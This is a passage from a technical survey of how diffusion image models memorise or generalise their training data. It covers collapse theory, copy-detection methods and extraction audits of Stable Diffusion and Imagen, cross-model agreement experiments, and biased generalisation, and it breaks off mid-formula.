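Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, calculated when one example takes over, an event they call collapse. One of their arguments compares volumes. Suppose the data have d independent Gaussian coordinates of unit variance, and the noise level is s. In high dimension, Gaussian noise has an almost fixed length, so the noisy versions of one example lie close to the surface of a ball of radius s√d around it. Noisy data as a whole occupy a larger ball of radius √(d(1 + s²)). Volume grows as the radius to the power d, so filling the large ball takes about

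(1 + 1/s²)^(d/2)

small ones. With fewer examples than this, the small balls hardly overlap. A typical noisy point then belongs to only one of them, and a single weight is close to 1. With more examples, many balls overlap at every point, the weights stay spread out, and the empirical score is almost the same as the true score.

For d = 1,000 and s = 1, the number of examples required is 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. The formula also gives the noise level at which the weights lock on for a training set of a given size:

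| Dimensions | Examples needed at s = 1 | Lock-on noise level with a million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 10¹⁵ | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 6.0 |

The first row is only a rough estimate because the formula assumes many dimensions. With a million examples in 1,000 dimensions, the example that the sampler will copy is determined while the noise is still six times as strong as the data. With a billion examples, the noise would still be 4.9 times as strong at that point.

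Biroli and colleagues tested the theory on photographs. They trained networks on 200 pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes, and on 2,000 small ImageNet pictures of pandas and seashores. They kept the training sets small so that the networks could come close to the empirical score. Partway through generation, they duplicated the unfinished sample and completed both versions with different noise. The two versions usually ended on different training pictures if they were split early, and on the same one if they were split late. The changeover came at about the noise level the theory predicts.

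Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* that lock-on comes early for ordinary training sets too. Flow matching is closely related to diffusion, but its samples follow a deterministic path from noise at time 0 to data at time 1. The training input at time t is t parts image and 1 − t parts noise. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, all but one of the weights had practically vanished before t = 0.2, when the input is still at least four fifths noise. With the same number of points in two dimensions, this happened much later.

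Another experiment used a hybrid sampler that followed the exact solution up to a chosen time and then switched to a trained network. Switching at t = 0.2 or earlier gave images as new as those the network generated alone. Switching at t = 0.4 or later gave almost the same image as following the exact solution to the end, so the network could no longer produce anything new.

### Data with fewer real dimensions

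The figure of 2⁵⁰⁰ assumes that all 1,000 coordinates vary independently, but the pixels of a photograph do not. Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Diffusion under the Manifold Hypothesis*, repeated the calculation for data on a surface of lower dimension and found that the exponent depends on the dimension of the surface instead of the number of pixels. If the surface is flat, for example, noise at right angles to it adds the same amount to the squared distance from y to every example, so it cancels out of the weights. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) also finds that the number of examples required grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface.

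If images varied in only 20 independent directions, about 1,000 examples would be enough to avoid collapse at noise level s = 1. But the sampler has to continue to much lower noise levels, and at s = 0.1 about 10²⁰ examples would be needed. Low-dimensional structure therefore delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. The delay is small for CIFAR-10, judging by the early lock-on that Bertrand and colleagues measured.

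Stopping the sampler early doesn't solve the problem either. Before the collapse, the sample is new but still very noisy. Achilli and colleagues calculated the stopping point at which the distribution of samples is closest to the true one, and found that it always comes after the collapse, so even a sampler that stops there returns a training example with some noise.

### Why this fit is not benign

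An exact fit determines a classifier's output only at the training inputs, so inductive bias can still select a function that generalises. The denoising objective leaves no such choice. Gaussian noise can carry any example to any location, so the loss depends on the denoiser's output everywhere, and only D(y) minimises it. (The minimum is not zero, because several examples could have produced the same noisy input.)

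The denoiser with the lowest training loss is also a poor denoiser of new data. For example, a training set might contain a million examples, each with 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates of unit variance, and the added noise might have the same strength, s = 1. The best denoiser for the true distribution then halves the noisy input y. Its squared error is about 500, both on the training examples and on new ones. The empirical denoiser has almost no error on the training examples, because the noisy input is enough to identify the original. On a new example, it returns an unrelated training example, with a squared error of about 1,700. A denoiser that always returned the mean of the data would have an error of only 1,000.

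The true score therefore has a higher training loss than the empirical one. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the gap equals the average squared difference between the two scores over the noised training data. For data in well-separated clusters, the gap is at least proportional to d/σ² at low noise levels, unless the number of examples is exponential in d. A network that had learned the true score could still lower its training loss by moving towards the empirical score, which copies the training set. This is not true of a classifier that has learned the true rule from correct labels, because its training error is already zero.

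Marion and Wu conclude that diffusion models need a new theory of generalisation. They argue that benign overfitting cannot explain these models, because it requires that a model can generalise while fitting its data as well as possible. They also reject classical theory, which explains generalisation by limits on what a model can represent. They object that commonly used networks are large enough to memorise their training sets, and that the gap between training and test performance reveals little about the quality of generated images.

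The argument against benign overfitting is very strong, because it follows from the formula for D(y) and not from any particular experiment. Marion and Wu also call the question of why large diffusion models don't copy essentially solved. In their view, training stops long before memorisation begins, because the time a model takes to memorise grows in proportion to the size of its training set. They want researchers to study what a model learns before that point. Their claim that the question is essentially solved is more open to dispute. Mirafzali and Marinescu, who survey the proposed explanations, point out that none of them alone can yet predict when a given model will memorise.

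### What keeps trained networks from the minimum

If the perfect solution only copies, a network can produce new images only by failing to reach it. The network's learned score must differ from the empirical score in a way that keeps it close to the true score, because random error would produce static or distorted copies.

Smoothing is one possible explanation for why trained networks don't only copy their training examples. At low noise, the empirical score changes direction abruptly at the border between regions dominated by different examples. A network that learns a blurred version of this border can produce samples that lie between the examples.

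The architecture may also rule out the exact solution. The weights in D(y) depend on the whole image, but a convolutional network may compute each output pixel from a small neighbourhood. Kamb and Ganguli argue that such a network matches patches instead of whole images, so different parts of one sample can come from different training images.

A third possibility is that the network lacks the capacity to represent the empirical score. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* proves that a network has to grow with the number of training examples to represent the empirical score, while a much smaller one can represent the true score. Bertrand and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained networks of a fixed size on different numbers of CIFAR-10 images. The networks matched the exact solution closely with 10 images, and less closely as the number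 of images grew.

A network large enough to copy its training set may not train for long enough to do so. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that networks first learn the smooth part of the empirical score, which is close to the true score, and learn the irregular part that depends on individual examples much later. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) analyses an idealised form of training in which the network's parameters barely move. In this setting, the model reaches the copying solution only after a time that grows faster than any power of the dimension. Before that, it spends a long phase overfitted but not yet copying. During this phase, it treats new inputs as if the data were pure noise, so avoiding copies does not guarantee good samples.

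Bertrand and colleagues also tested some researchers' suggestion that randomness in the training target keeps networks from memorising. Standard training compares the network's output with the one example that produced the noisy input, which equals the ideal answer only on average. Bertrand and colleagues replaced that example with a weighted average over as many as 1,000 examples, which is much closer to the ideal answer. The generated images improved slightly by the usual measures of quality. This is good evidence against the suggestion for image models, where a single example dominates the average for most of the process anyway.

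## How much trained diffusion models copy

A network that achieved a perfect fit would return only training examples. Trained networks do not fit perfectly, but they may come close for some examples. Researchers measure how often a network copies by generating many samples and searching the training set for matches. The rate they find depends heavily on what they count as a match.

### Recognising a copy

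A common rule for small datasets compares two distances. If x₁ is the training example nearest to a sample x, and x₂ is the second nearest, the sample counts as a copy when

|x − x₁| / |x − x₂| < 1/3.

*On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) takes this rule from Yoon and colleagues, who chose the threshold because it agrees well with human judgement. Suppose the five points on the parabola are the training set. A sample at (0.9, 0.81) is 0.21 from (1, 1) and 1.21 from (0, 0), so the ratio of these distances is 0.18 and the sample counts as a copy. A sample at (1.5, 2.25) is 1.35 from (1, 1) and 1.82 from (2, 4), so the ratio is 0.74 and the sample counts as new.

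The rule fails when the training set contains duplicates. If (1, 1) were in the set twice, both distances from (0.9, 0.81) would be 0.21, and the ratio would be 1. This is a serious weakness because models copy duplicated images more than others. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that the share of samples below the threshold does not show how many different training examples a model copied.

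A fixed limit on the distance to the nearest image also works badly, as Nasr, Hayes and colleagues found in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They measured the typical difference per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the generated images within 0.05 of a training image were blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble many photographs without copying any. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image and about as close to many others. A real copy was slightly farther from its original, at 0.07, but almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away. They therefore compared the nearest distance with the average distance to the 50 nearest images, which also reduces the effect of a single duplicate.

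Copies of larger pictures may be shifted, cropped or recoloured, which can change every pixel value. To detect these copies, researchers use a copy-detection network, usually SSCD, that turns each image into a list of features designed to change little under such edits. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) found a lot of copying among images with a similarity score above 0.5, and later studies have used the same threshold.

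A single similarity score for the whole picture can miss copying when a generated picture combines parts of several photographs. If it takes a car from one photograph and a tree from another, it can't be very close to both unless the two photographs are also close to each other. Somepalli and colleagues also tried a detector that compares the feature lists section by section and keeps the best match. Plain textures cause false positives because they score highly without being copies.

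The remaining test is for a person to compare the generated picture with the training picture. People notice copies that a formula misses, but they may disagree about borderline cases and can check only a small number of pairs.

### Searches of Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model whose training images come from LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. Nasr and colleagues selected the 350,000 training images with the most duplicates and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so they flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. They confirmed 94 copies by measuring the distance between generated pictures and training images, and inspecting pictures by eye brought the total to 109.

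The search found one copied image per 3,200 captions, even though it used captions that were especially likely to produce copies. However, it would usually miss an image that the model copies in fewer than 2% of attempts.

Nasr and colleagues repeated the search on Imagen, a larger Google model, with the 1,000 most duplicated images, and found 23 copies. The rate is far higher than for Stable Diffusion, but the comparison is unfair because the Stable Diffusion search used the 350,000 most duplicated images, a less extreme selection. A second test gives better evidence that Imagen copied more. They tried to extract the images least like the rest of each training set. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, and those 3 each appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

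Somepalli and colleagues generated pictures from 9,000 randomly chosen LAION captions and searched them for any object or background that also appeared in a training image. About 170 of the pictures, or 1.9%, scored above 0.5 for similarity. This is much higher than the rate Nasr and colleagues found, mainly because Somepalli and colleagues also counted pictures that reused only part of an image. None of the pictures matched the image whose caption had produced it. The true rate was probably higher, since the search covered less than 0.6% of the training data. A model trained on ImageNet showed no significant copying in 100,000 pictures.

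Using training captions as prompts can overstate how often ordinary users get copies, because the captions may contain phrases that trigger them. In a follow-up paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a sample of 100,000 prompts written by real users. About 1.2% of the generated images had a similarity score above 0.5 when compared with some 400 million training images, roughly 40% of the dataset. Some of these matches were false positives caused by plain textures, and the search would have missed copies of images in the rest of the dataset.

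### Duplicates and captions

Duplicates matter because, in the perfect denoiser's weighted average, an image that appears 100 times gets 100 times the weight of an equally close image that appears once. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates, although their method favoured such images. Somepalli and colleagues did not select for duplicates in their first study, yet the training images that the model's outputs closely matched still appeared 34 times on average, compared with 12 for a random training image.

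Captions also affect how much a model copies. As Kaiser and Kollmann explain in *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026), when a model generates from a label or caption, the perfect denoiser averages only over the training examples with that label or caption. If just one image has a certain caption, the perfect denoiser returns that image at every noise level. A real network shares what it learns between captions, so the effect is weaker but still large. Gu and colleagues found no copies among 10,000 samples from a model trained on all of CIFAR-10. When they gave the training images random labels, more than 65% of the samples were copies.

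In the follow-up study, Somepalli and colleagues separated the two causes by further training Stable Diffusion on small datasets. Copying increased when they repeated images together with their captions. When each repetition had a different caption, copying fell as the number of repetitions rose. Copying was lowest when every image had the same caption, "An image". They compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one item from memory. The key can be a short phrase. In their first study, adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a Stable Diffusion prompt produced one particular sofa from the training data about 20% of the time.

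An image can also be easy to copy because nothing else in the training set is like it. In *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026) observe that copied examples tend to be repeated or far from all the others. The outliers that Imagen reproduced fit this pattern. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), isolation had less effect as the training set grew.

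### Whole copies and reused layouts

Developers responded by removing duplicates from their training data. Whole-image copies are much rarer in models trained this way, according to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026). Partial copies have persisted. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes generated images that reproduce a training image largely intact but change part of it. Detecting the match requires masking the changed part.

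Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, measured how common different kinds of copying are. They used 1,826 prompts already known to trigger copies of 61 training images in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Most of the copying was of layout. Only 39 of the resulting pictures (2.1%) were pixel-level copies, and these reproduced 5 of the 61 images.

They also estimated how many of the 61 images were memorised, while limiting the expected share of false alarms to 5%. A picture generated from an image's caption will somewhat resemble that image even without copying. Comparing each image with random ones ignored this, and wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 images that the model had not memorised. To correct for it, they measured the same resemblance for 300 captions of images that were not memorised. After this correction, 36 of the 61 images counted as memorised when judged by the typical similarity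 of their generated pictures. About 46 did when judged by the highest similarity among 12 pictures, which also catches images that the model copies only occasionally. Inserting four random tokens, or word fragments, into each prompt cut the 36 to 11, as one would expect if the model needs the exact caption to reproduce an image.

By contrast, three quarters of the pictures Stable Diffusion 2 made from prompts known to trigger copying copied one of 164 candidate training images. But no training image counted as copied when Majhi and Bagchi compared it only with pictures made from its own caption. The model was copying templates, layouts shared by many training images, so it makes little sense to ask which single image it copied.

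In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) repeatedly added heavy noise to a picture and let Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it without a prompt. The picture eventually settled on a room with a yellow chair and stayed there for more than 2,000 cycles. The layout came back each time, while details such as the artwork on the wall kept changing. Online shops had used the same room to display many different prints. Such pictures vary in fewer directions than real photographs of rooms do, but they have not collapsed onto a single training image.

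Video models can copy movement as well as appearance. In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted a video's content as memorised if any frame reproduced a training frame. To detect copied motion, they compared how each part of the picture moved over several consecutive frames, ignoring still shots and simple camera pans. Both measures agreed well with human labels on 1,000 generated videos. The team extracted training videos from every open-source model they tested, and found that video models built on image generators can also reproduce the still images those generators were trained on.

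These results do not give a copying rate for the newest generators. The audited image models date from 2022, and Majhi and Bagchi's method requires access to the training images, which many developers keep private.

### Memorisation without a copied sample

A model can treat its training data differently from new data without reproducing any of it. Kaiser and Kollmann call this structural memorisation. They added the same amount of noise to training images and to held-out images, and compared the denoiser's average squared errors through the relative gap

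G(σ) = (held-out error − training error) / training error.

In the previous section's example with 1,000 Gaussian coordinates, the gap is zero for the best denoiser of the true distribution and very large for the empirical denoiser.

Established diffusion models trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all showed the gap when tested at 64 noise levels, with 8,192 images for each level. The gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets, and was concentrated at intermediate noise levels. Having seen an image before helps most at these levels, because at very high noise the denoiser can do little better than return an average of the whole dataset, and at very low noise the clean image is almost visible in the input.

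They reproduced this pattern with training and held-out points alternating around a circle. At intermediate noise levels, the exact denoiser pulls predictions towards individual training points, so the predictions fit training points better than the held-out points between them. Blurring the denoiser or adding training points reduced this difference in fit.

The gap also shrank sharply when they made a network denoise small patches separately and then reassembled them. Much of what the network had memorised therefore concerned how distant parts of an image fit together, which is consistent with the reuse of whole layouts in Stable Diffusion. They also found that the predictions made from half-finished samples were more similar to training images than to held-out ones, so a model can be biased towards its training data without producing exact copies.

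### Rare copies and typical samples

Diffusion models do copy training images, but mostly those that are duplicated, isolated or tied to a specific caption. The estimate of 1.2% for user prompts came from a search of about 40% of the training data. If copied images were equally common in the rest, the full rate would be about 3%. Even if the detector missed several times as many copies as it found, most generated images would still have no close match in the training set. A lookup table that returns whole training images therefore describes the typical sample poorly. These searches are much weaker evidence against a model that assembles pictures from small pieces of many training images, because its output need not closely match any single one.

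A model may have stored copies of training images even if a search finds none. Sharma and Martiniani recovered some memorised images that ordinary sampling rarely produces.

Samples that count as new also do not prove that the model has learned the true distribution. In the parabola example, the point (0, 1) is equally far from its three nearest training points, so its ratio is 1 and it counts as new, yet it is not on the curve. Majhi and Bagchi give an example in which the whole distribution is wrong. The data come from a ten-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and a generator that does not use the training set draws from one with standard deviation 0.7, so its samples are too close to the centre. An older statistical test wrongly reports copying here, because points near the centre tend to be closer to the training examples than real held-out points are. Majhi and Bagchi avoided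 this error by checking whether the samples were closer to the training examples than to held-out examples from the same source. Their test correctly found no sign of copying, but it was not designed to detect that the distribution was too narrow.

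## Whether models trained on different data learn the same distribution

Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so a generator cannot be compared with it directly. Kadkhodaie and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing generators with each other. They trained one denoiser on each of two non-overlapping sets of portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and then generated a picture from each denoiser using the same noise. The pictures should match if both denoisers have learned the distribution that the two sets came from, and differ if a denoiser's output depends on the particular faces in its training set.

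The comparison works for diffusion models because a distribution has only one score at each noise level. Two denoisers that have learned the same distribution therefore turn the same noise into the same picture. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) points out that this isn't true of older generators such as GANs, which turn noise into a picture in a single pass. Rotating a GAN's input noise changes which noise produces which picture but not the overall distribution of pictures, so two GANs could learn the same distribution and still turn the same noise into different pictures.

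### From one face to 100,000

Kadkhodaie and colleagues shrank the portraits to 80 × 80 pixels and removed near-duplicates, so that neither set contained a copy of an image in the other. Each denoiser was a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters. A U-Net is a convolutional network that repeatedly shrinks its input and then enlarges it. They varied the number of faces per set, N, from 1 to 100,000, and measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

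Up to N = 100, each model reproduced faces from its own training set, so the two models' outputs showed different people. At N = 1,000, the outputs still resembled particular training faces but were distorted in places. At N = 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces that resembled no image in either training set.

The number of training images needed depends on the data and the network. Smaller convolutional networks trained on different sets of 20,000 bedroom images, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, also gave nearly identical outputs. Larger images require a larger training set, but its size grows more slowly than the number of pixels.

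The two models did not always agree, even at N = 100,000. In one example, they followed similar paths until about the middle of sampling, then separated and ended on different faces. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) independently reported that different diffusion models map the same noise to nearly the same output.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues used a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, and they gave both models the same starting noise and the same sequence of added noise. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, reran the original models and varied the starting noise and the added noise separately. The average similarity was 0.91 when the models shared the added noise and 0.02 when they did not. With shared added noise, using different starting noise only lowered the similarity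 from 0.93 to 0.89. A deterministic sampler adds no noise, so the models can share only the starting noise, but Wang and colleagues still found strong agreement.

### Low variance and low error

At N = 100,000, the denoisers also had almost the same average error on training images as on test images. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of generated images, because two quite different functions can have the same average error. Comparing generated images tests the functions on the inputs that the sampler visits, and small differences between them can grow over many sampling steps. Two denoisers that had only memorised their training images would generate different images, because the two training sets have no image in common.

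Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance across training sets. They deliberately leave out bias, the other part of a model's avoidable error. Two denoisers that each always returned the average face of its training set would agree almost perfectly but be useless as generators. The evidence for low bias is the quality of the generated images, which they acknowledge does not guarantee it.

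The models also agree less about fine detail. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (Pavlova and Wei, 2025) repeated the experiment and compared the two models' scores on faces at several noise levels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the scores were very similar at σ = 1, but at σ = 0.001 their cosine similarity was only 0.55. Noise of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, and the sampler in the original experiment stops at σ = 0.05, so this disagreement does not affect the generated faces, but the two learned distributions do differ at the finest scale.

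### Waves that follow contours

Learning an arbitrary distribution takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension, and these portraits have 6,400 pixels. If 100,000 of them are enough, the network's inductive bias must suit photographs. To find out what that bias is, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined how the denoised image changes when the noisy image y changes slightly. Their networks have no additive constants, so they could write the output, approximately, as

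f(y) = Σ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ.

Each eₖ is a pattern the size of the whole image, and ⟨y, eₖ⟩ is the amount of that pattern in y. The shrinkage factor λₖ is close to 1 for patterns that the denoiser keeps and close to 0 for those it removes. The patterns and the factors change with y.

If the clean image contains an amount c of a pattern, the best shrinkage factor for that pattern is c²/(c² + σ²). With σ = 0.1, this is 0.99 for c = 1 and 0.01 for c = 0.01. Denoising therefore works well when a few patterns make up almost all of the clean image, because the denoiser can remove the other patterns along with the noise in them. Such patterns are difficult to find from the noisy image alone.

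In the network trained on 100,000 faces, the patterns were waves that ran along the contours of the face and across its smooth areas. Finer waves had smaller shrinkage factors. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call such a set of patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis, because the patterns oscillate ("harmonic") and follow the shapes in each image ("geometry-adaptive").

They then trained networks on artificial images for which the best patterns are known. One collection had smooth regions separated by smooth contours. Waves of this kind are close to optimal for such images, and the lowest achievable error shrinks in proportion to σ^(2α/(α+1)), where α measures the smoothness. With α = 4, halving σ cuts this error to about a third. The trained networks' errors shrank at rates that closely matched the optimal ones.

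As a control, they used images for which these waves are not the best choice. Each image showed a disk, and only the disk's position (two numbers), size and brightness and the background's brightness varied, so the images lie on a five-dimensional manifold. When the noise is low, the best denoiser keeps only the five directions along that manifold and has an error of 5σ². The network kept those five directions, but it also kept waves along the edge of the disk and in the background, which let extra noise through. The best denoiser for these images doesn't use those waves, so they must come from the network.

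However, not all diffusion models have a bias towards harmonic bases. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found these bases in standard U-Nets but not in diffusion transformers, which generalised better when trained on 1,000 or 10,000 images. As the training set grew, each part of a transformer's output came to depend mainly on nearby parts of the input. Limiting the early layers to nearby parts reduced the gap between training and test error. Harmonic bases may therefore be one result of a broader preference for local structure.

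### Interpolation between examples or a prior about images

A further control by Kadkhodaie and colleagues helps to separate a network's prior, meaning the assumptions it brings to the data, from interpolation between examples. They shuffled the pixels of every face in the same random way and trained a U-Net on the result. This shuffling preserves the distance between any two images, so each image keeps the same nearest neighbours and the data manifold keeps its shape. A method that relied only on distances to training examples would do exactly as well on the shuffled faces as on ordinary ones, and so would the best possible denoiser. The U-Net did much worse, so its success on ordinary faces must depend on assumptions about how pixels are arranged, which interpolation by distance does not use.

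The agreement between models is also hard to explain by local blending. Wang and colleagues trained models on two separate sets of 30,000 small portraits and found that outputs from models trained on different sets were closer to each other than to the nearest training images. A generator that blended a few neighbouring faces would have different faces to blend in each set.

But the prior cannot be the whole explanation, because the same kind of network produces faces or bedrooms depending on its training data. Wang and colleagues trace much of the agreement to two statistics that large random samples of the same data share almost exactly. These are the average image μ and the covariance matrix C, which records how the pixels vary together. The best linear denoiser uses nothing else:

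D(y) = μ + C(C + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ),

where I is the identity matrix. Samples from this denoiser were nearly identical for the two sets and looked similar to the networks' samples from the same noise. When Wang and colleagues deliberately divided the data so that the two halves had different averages or variances, the networks trained on them agreed markedly less.

Every training image contributes to μ and C, so this denoiser does not average the training images closest to the one it is producing. It is only part of the explanation, however. Samples closer to the linear prediction agreed more across training sets, but the correlation was weak (0.24). The deep networks also disagreed with each other much more than the linear theory predicts. A linear denoiser would do as well on images with rearranged pixels as on the originals, so it cannot explain why the U-Net failed on them.

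A model's prior about images matters most when there is little data. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that slight changes to a U-Net produced different faces from the same 1,000 training images and the same noise. With 30,000 images per set, Wang and colleagues got similar pictures even from a convolutional network and a transformer. The most plausible reading is that the models estimate statistics of the whole dataset with the help of their prior. That would be interpolation between examples only in a very loose sense.

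A model may also memorise some training images while generalising among others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analysed a denoiser with two layers of weights. Where training examples are few and far apart, training can converge to weights that are scaled copies of individual examples. Where many similar examples form a cluster, the weights can instead represent the main ways they vary. A model trained on unbalanced data can therefore memorise rare images and generalise among common ones, and the memorised images may barely affect the average similarity between two models.

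### Agreement without the main factor

*Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) calculates how much two models can agree and still be wrong, using a generator simple enough to solve exactly. The data are Gaussian in d dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is 1 + β. That direction represents a latent factor, a hidden cause that makes many measurements vary together, as lighting does for the pixels of a photograph. The generator estimates the covariance matrix from n examples, then produces samples by multiplying random noise by the square root of that estimate.

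They define three measures, all based on the absolute value of the cosine similarity:

- Memorisation, m, is the similarity between a generated sample and the closest training example, averaged over the noise.
- Convergence, q, is the similarity between the samples that two models with separate training sets produce from the same noise, again averaged over the noise.
- Latent recovery, Q, is the similarity between the two models' leading directions, meaning the direction in which each learned distribution varies most.

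Memorisation fades after a small number of examples, however many dimensions there are. When d is very large, m is 1 for a single example and falls roughly as √(2 ln n / n), to 0.30 for 100 examples and 0.12 for 1,000. Convergence takes far more data, because q depends on the number of examples per dimension, g = n/d. As g increases, q rises smoothly, reaching 0.72 at g = 1.

Latent recovery behaves differently. Q is zero until g reaches 1/β², and above that threshold it is

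Q = (β²g − 1) / (β(1 + βg)).

A strong factor with β = 4 has its threshold at one example for every 16 dimensions. A weak factor with β = 0.5 needs four examples per dimension. Maillard and Goldt's formulas give these values:

| Examples per dimension | Convergence q | Q for a strong factor (β = 4) | Q for a weak factor (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0 |
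| 4 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

At four examples per dimension, two models produce almost the same samples, though neither has learned the weak factor. Convergence doesn't reveal this because the factor affects only one of d directions, while the similarity of two samples depends on all of them. In this model, q controls the mismatch between the learned and true distributions summed over all dimensions, and Q controls the largest mismatch along any single direction. Maillard and Goldt add a simpler case in which two models learn the same few clusters of the data and miss the others. Their samples can be very close even though both models have learned the wrong distribution.

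Q has to be modified for real images. A few coarse patterns, such as broad areas of light and dark, account for most of the variation in photographs, so two models agree on the leading direction almost immediately. Maillard and Goldt therefore decompose each image into waves of different frequencies, put all the waves on the same scale, and compare the two models' leading patterns of correlation between waves. This modified Q jumped as the training set grew, both in diffusion models they trained and in the samples of Kadkhodaie and colleagues.

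They checked the measure by randomly shifting the waves in each portrait, which destroys the correlations between them but keeps their strengths. Simple linear generators fitted to the altered portraits agreed with each other as closely as before, while the modified Q stayed close to zero. So two generators can agree on how strong each wave should be without having learned how the waves are correlated. The exact results hold only for Gaussian data and linear models, but this check used real photographs.

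### Models that diverge while they improve

Agreement also depends on how long the models train. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained 15 U-Nets, each on a separate set of 1,024 greyscale portraits at 32 × 32 pixels, and compared their outputs throughout training. The outputs first became more alike, until different models produced nearly identical faces. They then diverged while the loss on test images was still falling. By the time the test loss reached its minimum, the faces could differ markedly and had started to resemble the closest faces in each model's training set.

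Garnier-Brun and colleagues call this phase biased generalisation. The model is still getting better at denoising new images, but its samples are closer to its training data than independent draws from the true distribution would be. Stopping training at the lowest test loss, a common precaution against memorising, would therefore not have prevented this bias. The nearest-neighbour ratio test classed fewer than one sample in 1,000 as a copy.

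Emmerling and colleagues found surprisingly close agreement between two models trained on only 500 butterfly pictures each. They trained for 50 epochs, while Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained for 1,000, so training may have stopped before the butterfly models' outputs could diverge.

With photographs, nobody can check whether diverging models are still approaching the true score. Garnier-Brun and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on artificial data with a known distribution. Each example is a sequence of 16 symbols from an alphabet of six. The computer starts with a single symbol and replaces it with a pair chosen at random with fixed probabilities. It then replaces each new symbol in the same way, for four rounds in total. Symbols close together usually share a recent ancestor, while those at opposite ends share only the first symbol.

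An exact algorithm can compute the best denoiser for such data, as well as coarser denoisers that use the short-range structure but ignore some of the higher levels of the tree. Comparing a network with each of these during training shows which levels it has learned.

The transformers learned short-range structure first. Models trained on different sequences stayed close together at this stage, because any large sample is enough to determine the short-range rules. With 12,000 training sequences, the models came closest to the denoiser that lacks only the top level, and then began to diverge from one another. They had too little data to learn that level properly, so each model's approximation of it was biased by its own training examples. The approximation still brought them closer to the exact denoiser, so the test loss kept falling. With 5,000 sequences, the models began to diverge after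 learning fewer levels, and the biased phase lasted longer. With 70,000, the bias was negligible.

The exact denoiser also explains why the test loss does not detect the drift. Garnier-Brun and colleagues split the loss into two terms. The first measures how far the network is from the exact denoiser, and the second measures whether the network's output is biased towards the true clean example beyond what the noisy input justifies. On new data, the second term averages to zero whatever the network outputs, because the network has no information about those examples beyond the noisy input. On training data, the network can lower this term by biasing its output towards the training examples. Both terms fell during the biased phase.

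As a more direct check, they added noise to a sequence, had the network remove it, and counted how many symbols matched the original. When test loss was lowest, the network restored training sequences more accurately than new ones. Earlier in training, when its samples were least biased, they detected no difference.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues found the same problem in a generator that doesn't use a neural network. They built it by slightly blurring the training sequences, with no training, and adjusted the amount of blur. The setting with the lowest test loss again produced samples that were too close to the training data. The experiments used small images and short sequences, so they do not show how large the effect is in commercial image generators.

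## How a smoothed score produces samples between training points

Blurring the training data is a crude way to generate new samples. *Closed-Form Diffusion Models* (Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon, 2023) instead blurs the empirical score. Without blurring, this exact score leads the sampler back to the training examples. A trained network's score is probably blurred too, because networks tend to learn the broad shape of a function before its fine detail. Scarvelis and colleagues blurred the score with a formula instead of a network, so they could work out what blurring alone does to the samples.

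### Averages of training examples

Their sampler starts from the best denoiser D for the training set, which returns a weighted average of the training examples. It evaluates D at M slightly shifted copies of the noisy input y and takes the mean,

(1/M) [D(y + bz₁) + … + D(y + bz_M)],

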